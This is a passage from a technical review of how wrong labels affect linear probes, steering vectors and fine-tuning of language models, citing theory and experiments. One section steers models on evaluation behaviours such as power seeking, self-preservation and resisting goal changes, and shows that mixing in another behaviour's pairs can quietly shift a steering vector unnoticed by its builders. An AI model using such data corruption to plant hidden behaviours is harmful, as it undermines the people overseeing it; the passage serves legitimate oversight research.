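The logistic loss is curved, and in the worst case random label flips can make it fail completely. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves this for a family of convex losses that never rise as the score for the correct label grows and that level off at zero. The paper is about boosting, which combines many weak rules into a weighted vote, but its argument also covers a linear probe without an offset. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, the paper constructs a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly with clean labels, but on which the classifier that minimises the loss on the flipped labels gets half the examples wrong.

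The dataset has four examples, all truly positive:

- one at $(1, 0)$, far out on the correct side
- one at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$, which they call the puller
- two at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, which they call the penalisers

The direction $(1,0)$ gives all four a positive score. Let $\gamma = 0.02$ and flip 10% of labels at random. The logistic loss would be lowest if every example were given a 90% probability of being positive, which means a score of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. No linear score can do that, because one example lies so much further out than the others. A large weight on the first coordinate would bring the three close examples up to the right score, but would give the flipped copies of the far example a very large loss. The lowest loss a linear score can reach is at about $w = (2.5, 9.3)$, where the puller scores about 1 and the penalisers score $-0.14$, so half of the examples are on the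 wrong side. The average of the same four examples points along $(1.06, 0.06)$, which classifies them all correctly, and random flips shorten this average without changing its direction.

Adding a negative example opposite each positive one, at $(-1, 0)$ and so on, gives two equally common classes without changing the solution. The best offset is then zero, so giving the probe an offset doesn't help either.

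Van Rooyen and colleagues drew training sets of 800 examples from a dataset of this kind and flipped 40% of the labels. Classifiers trained with the hinge loss misclassified 42% of test examples on average, while those trained with the unhinged loss misclassified none. Long and Servedio also built a version with 21 yes-or-no features, where a majority vote of the features would always be right. After they flipped 10% of the labels, a booster based on the logistic loss had an average training error of 30%.

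These datasets were chosen to be difficult. If each class is a round cloud, as in the worked example with 4,096 dimensions, a logistic probe also finds the right direction given unlimited data, because turning away from it would only add noise to the scores. The theorem shows that logistic probes lack the guarantee that the difference of means has, not that they usually fail.

A strong penalty on the squared length of $w$ restores the guarantee. It keeps all scores close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line and so almost matches the unhinged loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the direction found with any smooth loss in this family approaches the one found with the unhinged loss. The penalty thus makes a logistic probe robust by turning it into a difference-of-means probe. Long and Servedio show that a cap on the sum of the absolute weights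 doesn't have this effect, and neither does stopping a booster early. Boosters adjust one weight at a time, and the first adjustment can be the wrong one. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and its first step from zero is along the difference of means.

Squared loss, $(s - y)^2$, avoids the theorem in another way, because it also penalises scores that are too high on the correct side. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, show why flips can't turn its solution, which is

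$$w = \mathbb{E}[h h^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,h].$$

The first factor doesn't involve the labels, and random flips multiply the second by $1-2r$. (If the flip rate varies with the content of the example, it no longer factors out and the guarantee is lost.)

Robust in this sense means only that flipped labels do no further harm. On the four examples above, squared loss misclassifies the two penalisers even when every label is correct. The unhinged loss can also fail with correct labels. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, describe a dataset in which two distant groups of examples dominate the average, so the remaining group, which is half of the data, is misclassified. A linear classifier could separate this dataset perfectly, but one trained with the unhinged loss does no better than guessing, with or without label errors.

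### Flexible models and memorised errors

Long and Servedio's counterexample needs a classifier too simple to give all four examples the same score. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, accordingly blame linear separators for the failure, and not the loss or the algorithm. A sufficiently flexible learner doesn't have the problem. If a program with features $x$ is safe with probability $p(x)$, then after flips at rate $r$ it carries a "safe" label with probability

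$$(1-2r)\,p(x) + r,$$

which is above one half exactly when $p(x)$ is. At $r = 0.3$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66, and the more likely verdict is still "safe". Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that a learner free to choose any function is robust under the logistic loss and most other standard losses.

Fine-tuning is much closer to that ideal than a linear probe is, so with unlimited data, random errors would give no reason to prefer a direction. With finite data, however, a program usually has only one label, and a flexible model can fit that label individually. Nearest-neighbour voting illustrates the difference between fitting single labels and averaging over them. If a program's neighbours all belong to its true class and 30% of their labels are wrong, copying the nearest label gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, while a majority vote among 15 neighbours is wrong only 5% of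 the time. A fine-tuned model may average over similar examples or memorise each one, whereas the difference of means can only average.

The aim of early stopping is to end training while the model is still averaging over the labels. Suppose reviewers have marked 70 of 100 similar programs "safe" and wrongly marked the other 30 "unsafe". While the model still gives both labels similar probability, each label pushes the weights about equally hard, and because the programs are similar, the pushes lie along nearly the same line. The 30 "unsafe" pushes cancel 30 of the "safe" ones, leaving about 40 of the 100 towards "safe", the same factor of 0.4 as in the difference of means. To fit the 30 wrong labels, the model has to use whatever distinguishes those programs from the other 70, which normally takes longer.

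Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and data that fall into tight clusters. For two classes labelled $-1$ and $+1$, their theorem allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. Early in training, the network predicts the correct class for every example, including the mislabelled ones, and it can overfit the wrong labels only by moving its weights far from their starting values. They also trained a network with 4.8 million weights on images of handwritten digits, after replacing the labels of up to half the images with random digits. The network assigned nearly all the training images to their true digit when they stopped training early, but it fitted the wrong labels and did worse on new images when they trained it for a long time.

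Language models can go through the same two stages. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models learned arithmetic from examples that included false sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. About 4,000 steps into training, they gave the correct answer to nearly all of the false examples, even though they had never seen that answer for those sums. They memorised the false answers only later.

But models don't always learn the correct labels first. Once a model gives mostly correct answers, the wrong labels produce the largest errors and therefore the largest updates to the model. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that when every training step used the whole dataset, models fitted the wrong labels in arithmetic tasks faster than the correct ones from the beginning. Stopping training early wouldn't have prevented those models from learning the errors.

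A model can also memorise errors and still answer other questions well. By the end of training, the models in *Reason to Rote* had memorised the false sums but were still almost perfect on new sums. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports a similar result for pictures of cats and dogs. Five kinds of network memorised every random label, while their test error stayed close to its lowest point. The number of labels a fine-tuned model has memorised is therefore little guide to how much the errors have harmed it, and only testing it on new examples can show that.

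Pretraining seems to slow the memorisation of wrong labels. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, studied image networks that had first learned, without labels, to recognise altered copies of the same picture. In these networks the main directions of variation line up with the true classes, and little other variation remains to distinguish a mislabelled picture. A linear layer trained on top of the frozen network could hardly memorise wrong labels. Fine-tuning the whole network also worked well at first but eventually overfitted the errors. This partly supports the pretraining argument, because much of the tolerance came from the representation, but only the frozen network kept its advantage during long training. Restricting what fine-tuning can change may also help. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in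 LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that small adapters were generally more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning.

A team that fine-tunes must also decide when to stop, and for random errors it can do so without trusted labels. If held-out labels are flipped at rate $r$, a model with true error rate $E$ appears to have an error rate of

$$r + (1-2r)\,E,$$

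so the best version of the model still looks best. At 30% flips, versions with true error rates of 10% and 15% would appear to have error rates of 34% and 36%. The gap between them narrows from five points to two, and the team needs a larger held-out set to see it.

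## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

The calculations above treat activations as tidy clouds of points. To see what label errors do in real language models, researchers start from labels they trust, corrupt a known share, and measure how much worse the result gets. The most useful experiment would train a probe, build a steering vector and fine-tune the same model, all on the same corrupted labels. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such study. Researchers have tested each method separately, and one experiment compares a direction-based edit with fine-tuning. Most of these experiments corrupt the data at random, so their results mainly apply to random label errors.

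### Steering vectors from corrupted pairs

Anderson and colleagues built steering vectors for three open models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They took six behaviours from test questions published by the AI company Anthropic: seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive, preferring immediate rewards, coordinating with other AI systems, and resisting changes to one's goals. Each behaviour had 1,000 contrast pairs, each a question with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researchers computed the difference of means from 800 pairs and tested it on the other 200. They mainly measured the average gap between the steered model's scores for the two answers.

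They then corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs in one of three ways:

- replacing both answers with strings of random characters
- swapping the labels, so that the answer with the behaviour counts as the one without it
- replacing the pair with a pair for one of the other five behaviours

One formula covers all three. Let $v$ be the clean steering vector, $r$ the share of corrupted pairs, and $u$ the difference of means within the corrupted pairs alone. The expected steering vector is

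$$(1-r)\,v + r\,u.$$

Random strings show no behaviour on either side, so $u$ is about zero and the vector shrinks to $(1-r)v$. Swapping the sides gives $u = -v$, which scales the vector by $1-2r$, as random label flips do. If the pairs come from another behaviour, $u$ is that behaviour's direction, which can point anywhere.

The measurements fit this well. Random text and swaps both shortened the vector and hardly turned it, but swaps shortened it much more. Random text had little effect on steering even at 40%, while swapping more than 20% of the pairs clearly weakened steering for most behaviours. By the formula, 20% swaps and 40% random text both leave 0.6 of the length, which would explain why steering tolerates about twice as much random text as swapping.

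It is a little surprising that the swaps turned the vector so little, since flipping 30% of the labels in the worked example, with 4,096 dimensions and 500 labels per class, lowered the cosine from 0.93 to 0.70. The difference is probably due to the contrast pairs. Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so whatever the question adds to the activations cancels in the subtraction, leaving much less sampling noise to turn the vector.

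A vector that is too short is easy to repair by raising the steering strength $\alpha$. The researchers set $\alpha$ using the clean vector and kept it fixed, so a shorter vector meant a weaker push. They point out that steering could be almost immune to swaps if $\alpha$ were free to adjust, although a team would need some trusted labels to know how far to raise it. Increasing the training set to 8,068 pairs made the results vary less between runs, but the corruption did about as much harm as before, as one would expect when the shrinkage depends only on the share of wrong labels.

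*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a similar loss of steering strength in a method that trains a classifier to decide how strongly to steer on each input. The experiment added random noise to the training activations but left the labels unchanged. With heavy noise, the classifier gave every input a value of about 0.5, so steering was roughly half as strong as usual.

### Corrupted pairs that share a theme

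Corrupting the data with another behaviour's pairs can change the vector's direction as well as shorten it. The table applies the formula to 30% corruption, assuming that both behaviours have directions of length 1. Anderson and colleagues measured the cosine of −0.67 between coordinating with other AI systems and resisting changes to one's goals, and the cosine of 0.80 between coordinating and seeking power.

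| Source of the corrupted 30% | Push towards the wanted behaviour | Push towards the other behaviour, clean data | Push towards the other behaviour, corrupted data | Cosine with the clean vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.70 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Swapped labels | 0.40 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Opposed behaviour (−0.67) | 0.50 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.91 |
| Unrelated behaviour (0) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
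| Similar behaviour (0.80) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Mixing in pairs from an opposed behaviour weakened the wanted behaviour and strengthened the opposed one. The table suggests that part of this strengthening is only the loss of a side effect. For example, a clean vector for coordinating with other AI systems also suppresses resistance to changed goals, and the corrupted vector suppresses it much less. Pairs from a similar behaviour had smaller, less consistent effects and in several cases improved steering, but they still biased the model towards that behaviour. In a few of the tests on Mistral and OLMo, the mixed-in behaviour didn't become stronger.

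Anderson and colleagues judge this to be the most harmful of the three corruptions, even though, according to the formula, swaps reduce the intended push more. A larger $\alpha$ can restore the vector's length but not its direction. When the researchers added artificial points to rotate the vector by a chosen angle, steering kept working as long as the vector stayed within a cone around the clean direction, though runs differed widely.

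The experiments also suggest that a team might not notice the injected behaviour. When 10% to 20% of the labels are corrupted, the wanted behaviour still responds to steering much as it should, and steering with corrupted vectors hardly changed the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge. The team would have to suspect the other behaviour and test for it specifically. Honest mistakes could have a similar effect if they are systematic. For example, if reviewers often mistake tidy code for safe code, many of their wrong labels will have tidiness in common, and the formula then applies with $u$ pointing towards tidiness.

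### A robust average and where it backfires

Steering vectors are built from averages, and statisticians have developed averages that are less sensitive to a minority of bad data points. Lee and Valiant's version worked best here. It computes the ordinary average, marks out a region around it, gives points outside the region less weight the further away they are, and averages again.

Suppose that along the clean direction, answers with the behaviour sit at $+1$ and answers without it at $-1$. With 20% of the labels swapped, ten answers labelled as showing the behaviour include eight at $+1$ and two at $-1$, so their average is $0.6$. The two mislabelled answers are 1.6 from that average, and the correctly labelled ones are only 0.4 from it. If the estimator gives the mislabelled answers a quarter of the normal weight, the average rises to $(8 - 0.5)/8.5 \approx 0.88$. With 40% swapped, the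 initial average is $0.2$ and the distances are 1.2 and 0.8, so the mislabelled answers no longer stand out much.

The robust average nearly restored normal steering under random text and swaps of up to 30%, but did less well at 40%. Under swaps, it mostly corrected the vector's length and left its angle unchanged. It removed most of the harm from opposed behaviours, and it barely weakened steering when the data were clean.

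The estimator can do worse than the ordinary average when the unwanted pairs come from a similar behaviour. The researchers built a vector for seeking wealth and mixed in pairs about seeking power. The estimator gave less weight to the wealth-seeking answers, and the resulting vector pointed more towards power-seeking than the ordinary average did. The estimator has no information about which group the team wants. It favours examples near the middle of the data, so it gives less weight to the wanted ones if they are more scattered than the others.

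Most other robust averages did no better than the ordinary one. Some are designed to remove outliers but often detected none. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the activations violate these methods' assumptions. The methods typically require bell-shaped data and many more examples than dimensions, but a steering dataset may have 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions. Averaging the differences within pairs, instead of averaging each pile separately, didn't help either.

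### A direct comparison with fine-tuning

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing the use of a direction with fine-tuning on the same wrong labels. The goal was to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019 with 355 million weights, write less toxic text. Each training pair consisted of an ordinary passage and a toxic counterpart deliberately produced with a text generator.

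The fine-tuning method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts of which one is preferred. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model continues the prompt $x$ with the text $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the model in training. For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

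where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from before and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the preferred text twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626. If the label is the wrong way round, the same change raises the loss to 0.765, so training pushes the model towards the toxic text.

The direction-based method, ProFS, edits the weights once, without gradient descent. It works as follows.

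1. Run both texts of each pair through the model and subtract the activations, which gives one difference vector $t_i$ per pair.
2. Remove from these vectors the direction of the average non-toxic activation, which mostly reflects common words and punctuation.
3. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $T$ and find its top singular vectors, the directions along which the rows extend furthest. For GPT-2 the researchers kept two.
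4. Change the weights in the model's upper layers so that these layers can no longer write anything along those two directions.

Both methods received 500 pairs, and the researchers swapped the labels in up to half of them. They then gave the models prompts known to provoke toxic replies and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity detector. The unmodified model scored 48.0.

| Share of pairs swapped | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
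|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| 20% | 44.6 | 26.7 |
| 30% | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 40% | 48.0 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 51.4 | 28.2 |

With 40% of the labels swapped, DPO produced no improvement, while ProFS worked almost as well as with perfect labels. ProFS made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, which DPO hardly affected, but this decline was the same at every level of corruption.

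### Why swapped labels don't affect ProFS

The top singular vector of $T$ is the direction $u$ of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i (t_i \cdot u)^2 = u^\top T^\top T\, u, \qquad T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top.$$

Swapping the two texts of a pair changes $t_i$ to $-t_i$. Since

$$(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_i t_i^\top,$$

the matrix $T^\top T$ stays the same, and so do all the singular vectors. The edit doesn't depend on their sign either, because removing everything along $u$ is the same as removing everything along $-u$.

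Two pairs are enough to see how this differs from averaging. Let the difference vectors be $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their average is $(3, 0)$, and their top singular vector also lies along the first coordinate. Now swap the second pair, which turns $(3,-1)$ into $(-3, 1)$. The average becomes $(0, 1)$, at a right angle to the old one. In both cases

$$T^\top T = \begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

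and the top singular vector is still along the first coordinate. In the real experiment the labels enter only through the average non-toxic activation in step 2. Toxic and non-toxic texts have nearly the same average direction in GPT-2, so swaps barely change it. Uppaal and colleagues note that swapping every single pair gives the original result back.

Swapping the labels within pairs therefore doesn't affect ProFS, which needs to know which two texts belong together but not which of them is toxic. The method still relies on supervision, because each pair was supposed to contain one toxic and one non-toxic text with the same beginning, and whoever built the pairs had to know which was which. ProFS still worked when some of the supposedly toxic texts weren't really toxic. But if the two sides had also differed consistently in length or subject, the top singular vectors might have captured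 that difference too. The third and fourth singular vectors already seemed to represent general topics such as politics, so somebody also had to choose the right number of vectors to keep.

The secure and insecure program pairs of Lu and colleagues would suit ProFS well, because the programs in a pair differ only in one known choice. Code reviewers would rarely have such pairs. A team that has only its reviewers' verdicts on separate programs would have to pair a program marked "safe" with one marked "unsafe". If 30% of the programs in each group are mislabelled, only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of these pairs contain one safe and one unsafe program. The two programs would also differ in purpose, length and style, and the top singular vectors might well represent one of those differences instead. Steering a model towards safe code also requires knowing which end of the direction is safe, which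 a few trusted labels can show.

The comparison with DPO is therefore weaker evidence about directions in general than it appears from the table. A difference of means does use the labels, and swaps shorten it. Uppaal and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the first step of DPO is also an average over pairs, and a swapped pair enters that average with the wrong sign. By the earlier formula, an averaging method gets about as much information from 500 pairs with a share $r$ swapped as from $500(1-2r)^2$ clean ones, which is 180 at 20% swaps and 80 at 30%. The researchers also trained DPO on smaller clean datasets. With 100 pairs it reached a toxicity of 46.1, close to the 45.8 it reached on 500 pairs with 30% swapped. So the swaps seem to have hurt DPO roughly as much as losing the corresponding amount of data would have. ProFS already reached 30.6 with 50 clean pairs. A difference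 of means might also need less data than DPO, which would leave more room for random errors, but the experiment didn't include one.

In the same study, an existing method called Toxification Reversal uses a direction that does depend on which side is labeled positive. It runs the model with a positive and a negative instruction and steers away from the difference. This lowered toxicity to 27.9, but raised it to 54.9 when the two instructions were swapped. Swapping them is a harsher test than swapping half of the pairs, because all of the information is then wrong.

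### Probes trained on flipped labels

The broadest test on probes is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They randomly flipped a share of the training labels, at eleven levels from 0% to 50%, then trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B and tested them on correct labels.

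The researchers wanted to find out whether sparse autoencoders help. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Wrong labels might do less harm to a probe that uses only the most relevant features. The researchers compared a probe on 128 such features with an ordinary logistic probe on all 3,584 entries of the activation vector. The feature probe was not meaningfully better, however many labels were wrong, and it was worse on average. The researchers found the same with Llama-3.1-8B.

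The probe on features had far fewer adjustable numbers than the ordinary probe but tolerated random errors no better. This counts somewhat against the idea that tolerance comes from having few adjustable numbers. However, the ordinary probe had a penalty on large weights, which also limits memorisation, and rewriting the activations as features loses some information. The experiment didn't include fine-tuning, so it can't show whether either probe tolerates more errors than a fine-tuned model.

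When the researchers varied the amount of training data or the balance between the two classes, they used held-out data to choose the kind of probe for each task. They did not do this in the tests with flipped labels, because some held-out labels were flipped too and would have made the choice arbitrary. Menon and colleagues showed that random flips preserve the ranking of probes by AUROC on average, but these held-out sets had at most about 200 examples, so noise could change the ranking. At 30% flips, a true difference of 0.05 in AUROC shrinks to 0.02, while an AUROC measured on 200 examples is typically off by about 0.04.

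Kantamneni and colleagues also found accidental label errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One sparse-autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the labels it conflicted with looked wrong. The researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. By that standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels.

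The researchers trained three classifiers on the original labels: a logistic probe on the full activations, a probe on 128 features, and a threshold on the single feature. Measured against the majority verdicts, all three were about as accurate as the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single feature did best and the logistic probe clearly did worst, so the logistic probe, which had the most parameters to fit, had copied the most mistakes. This supports the pointing argument in the case of natural errors, which probably depend on the sentence.

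But if all three classifiers are equally accurate overall, one that does better on the mislabelled sentences must do worse on the others. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are mislabelled, and two classifiers each agree with the majority verdict on 75% of all sentences. If one is right on 20% of the mislabelled sentences and the other on 50%, they are right on about 93% and 83% of the rest. The single feature therefore reproduced fewer labelling errors without being more accurate overall at classifying grammar. The majority verdicts also came from language models, whose criteria for grammar may overlap with those encoded in another language model's features.

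### Fine-tuning on corrupted data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of three kinds of corruption on fine-tuning GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (half a billion), and Llama-2 (seven billion). Each model was tested on classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. Corrupting a label meant reversing the verdict on a review, or substituting the answer to a different question or an unrelated translation. The other two kinds of corruption left the labels alone and added typing errors or grammatical mistakes to the input. The scores below are the percentage of correct answers for reviews, word overlap with the right answer (F1) for questions, and similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

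| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
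| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Errors in the input barely lowered scores and sometimes raised them slightly. Wrong labels did much more harm. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered scores on reviews by only 0.6 to 3.7 points, but reversing 40% lowered them by 9 to 37 points and left Qwen2 not far above guessing. A model that averaged over similar reviews would still have answered correctly with 40% of the labels reversed, so these models evidently didn't average well enough.

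Individual results in the table are unreliable. Llama-2 scored higher on reviews with 30% wrong labels than with clean data, and it did far worse on questions with 30% wrong labels than with 40%. Neither difference is likely to be a real effect. The two larger models' performance barely dropped on translation, perhaps because unrelated translations share no pattern that would push the model towards the same wrong output. That explanation doesn't fit the question task, where the substituted answers were just as unrelated.

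In the same study, fine-tuning on wrong labels changed the models' activations mainly in the layers that carry the most information about the task, usually the later ones. The activations changed even when the model's answer stayed the same. Training a probe can't cause this damage. A team that later obtains better labels can train a new probe, but after fine-tuning it would have to return to the original weights.

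Evidence on whether small adapters help is mixed. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) finds that adapters with a lower rank, and so fewer adjustable numbers, can't fully memorise wrong labels. But *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* repeated the GPT-2 review test with 40% of the labels wrong and found that adapters reached 73.9% accuracy, slightly below the 75.5% from full fine-tuning.

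*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports an even more favourable result for adapters, but it shows very little. A model trained on deliberately mislabelled Amazon reviews did as well on other tasks as one trained on correct labels. On film reviews, accuracy was 48.8% with wrong labels and 48.7% with correct ones. Guessing between positive and negative would score about the same, so the correct labels hadn't taught the model anything useful for that task either.

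All of these fine-tuning experiments used artificial errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study in which Zhu and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, tolerated artificial errors but did substantially worse with realistic ones that depended on the content of the example.

### An older result from image recognition

Image recognition researchers compared frozen and fine-tuned features under label errors before language models became the main subject. In *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) started from a network that had learned from images without labels, much like the networks of Xue and colleagues. They either froze it and trained a probe, a single linear layer, on top, or fine-tuned the whole network. They tried both options with six training methods designed for wrong labels,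 for example by giving less weight to examples whose labels look wrong.

Fine-tuning was more accurate than keeping the network frozen at all but the highest error rates. When 40% of the labels were replaced at random, the best overall method reached 94.6% accuracy with fine-tuning and 90.9% with the frozen network on a dataset with ten classes. On a dataset with 100 classes, it reached 74.8% and 64.0%. When 95% of the labels were replaced, the frozen network was more accurate on the 100-class dataset under three of the six methods.

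These methods relied on information that a team with weak oversight might lack. The best one was given the true error rate, and three others used a small set of trusted labels. Results were different with ordinary training. Nodet and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on wrong labels did a lot of harm, while a classifier on frozen features still performed well.

Most of fine-tuning's lead in these experiments had little to do with label errors. When all the labels were correct, the same method scored 2.8 points higher with fine-tuning than with a frozen network on the ten-class dataset, and 7.9 points higher on the larger one. With 40% of the labels wrong, the frozen network's score fell by only 0.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. A single linear layer on top of the frozen network was too limited to make full use of even correct labels.

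## What a direction gives up when the labels are good

A method can lose little accuracy to wrong labels and still be less accurate than the alternative, as the frozen network was in most of the tests by Nodet and colleagues. Whether a direction is worth using depends on the label error rate above which it beats fine-tuning.

### The crossing point

Suppose, for illustration, that a fraction $r$ of the labels is wrong, and that a probe is $88 - 10r$ per cent accurate while a fine-tuned model is $95 - 45r$ per cent accurate.

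| Wrong labels | Probe (invented) | Fine-tuned model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 95 |
| 10% | 87 | 90.5 |
| 20% | 86 | 86 |
| 30% | 85 | 81.5 |
| 40% | 84 | 77 |

The lines cross when 20% of the labels are wrong. For straight lines, the crossing point is the gap with perfect labels divided by the difference between the slopes, here $7/35$. If the probe started 20 points behind instead of 7, the lines would cross at 57%, where the labels are worse than coin flips, so the probe would never be the better choice. Real curves bend, but a large initial gap has the same effect.

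*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) compares a linear probe on a frozen network with a network fine-tuned after probing, using photographs in ten classes labelled by human annotators. With correct labels, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 95.9% against the probe's 90.2%. With one annotator's labels, about 17% of them wrong, the two were about level. With the worst of three annotators' labels, about 40% wrong, fine-tuning fell to 71.9% and the probe only to 85.3%. Annotators' mistakes depend partly on the picture, so this isn't a test of purely random errors, and the figures for ten classes don't carry over to a choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

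A crossing point exists because fine-tuning can improve or damage a model's activations. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four image networks after randomly changing 10% or 90% of the labels. With 10% changed, the activations of each class formed clearer clusters than before fine-tuning, but with 90% changed, the activations of different classes mixed together. They propose training a probe first, using it to select the examples whose labels look right, and fine-tuning on those.

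### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model towards it, using 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma-2 models. Each concept had 144 training texts. Another language model wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers, so the labels were fairly clean.

In the detection test, each method scored new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the models followed everyday instructions while the method tried to bring in the concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

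$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while one that rambles about the concept and ignores the instruction scores nothing. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit along a few directions | – | 0.741 |
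| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained edit along one direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means was among the best detectors. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. The detection test also didn't include a fine-tuned classifier, so it can't show that a probe performs as well as one.

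In steering, the difference of means scored far below the LoRA adapters. Even if label errors halved the adapters' score, the adapters would still beat a difference of means computed from perfect labels, so the difference of means is unlikely to overtake them at a realistic error rate on this task. Results can differ elsewhere. For example, the direction-based edit of Uppaal and colleagues beat fine-tuning even with perfect labels.

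The logistic probe was nearly the best detector and the worst steering method in the table. A direction that separates the two classes is enough for detection, but it can steer the model only if later layers act on it. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction but scored more than twice as high as the difference of means at steering, because gradient descent chose its direction for its effect on the model's output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark with sparse autoencoder features that they selected using labelled data. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from how the direction is found. However, the better methods have a drawback under weak oversight, because the proof that random label errors don't change the direction of the difference of means doesn't cover a direction that gradient descent has fitted to the labelled texts.

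*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods using pairs of texts that answer the same instruction. On the smaller Gemma model, the difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, 1.08 for LoRA and 0.92 for RePS, which trains a direction on preference pairs (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025). No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more harm to the model's other abilities. The difference of means did have one advantage for a team with few good labels, since it reached a large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while LoRA needed more.

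### Why steering fails on some inputs

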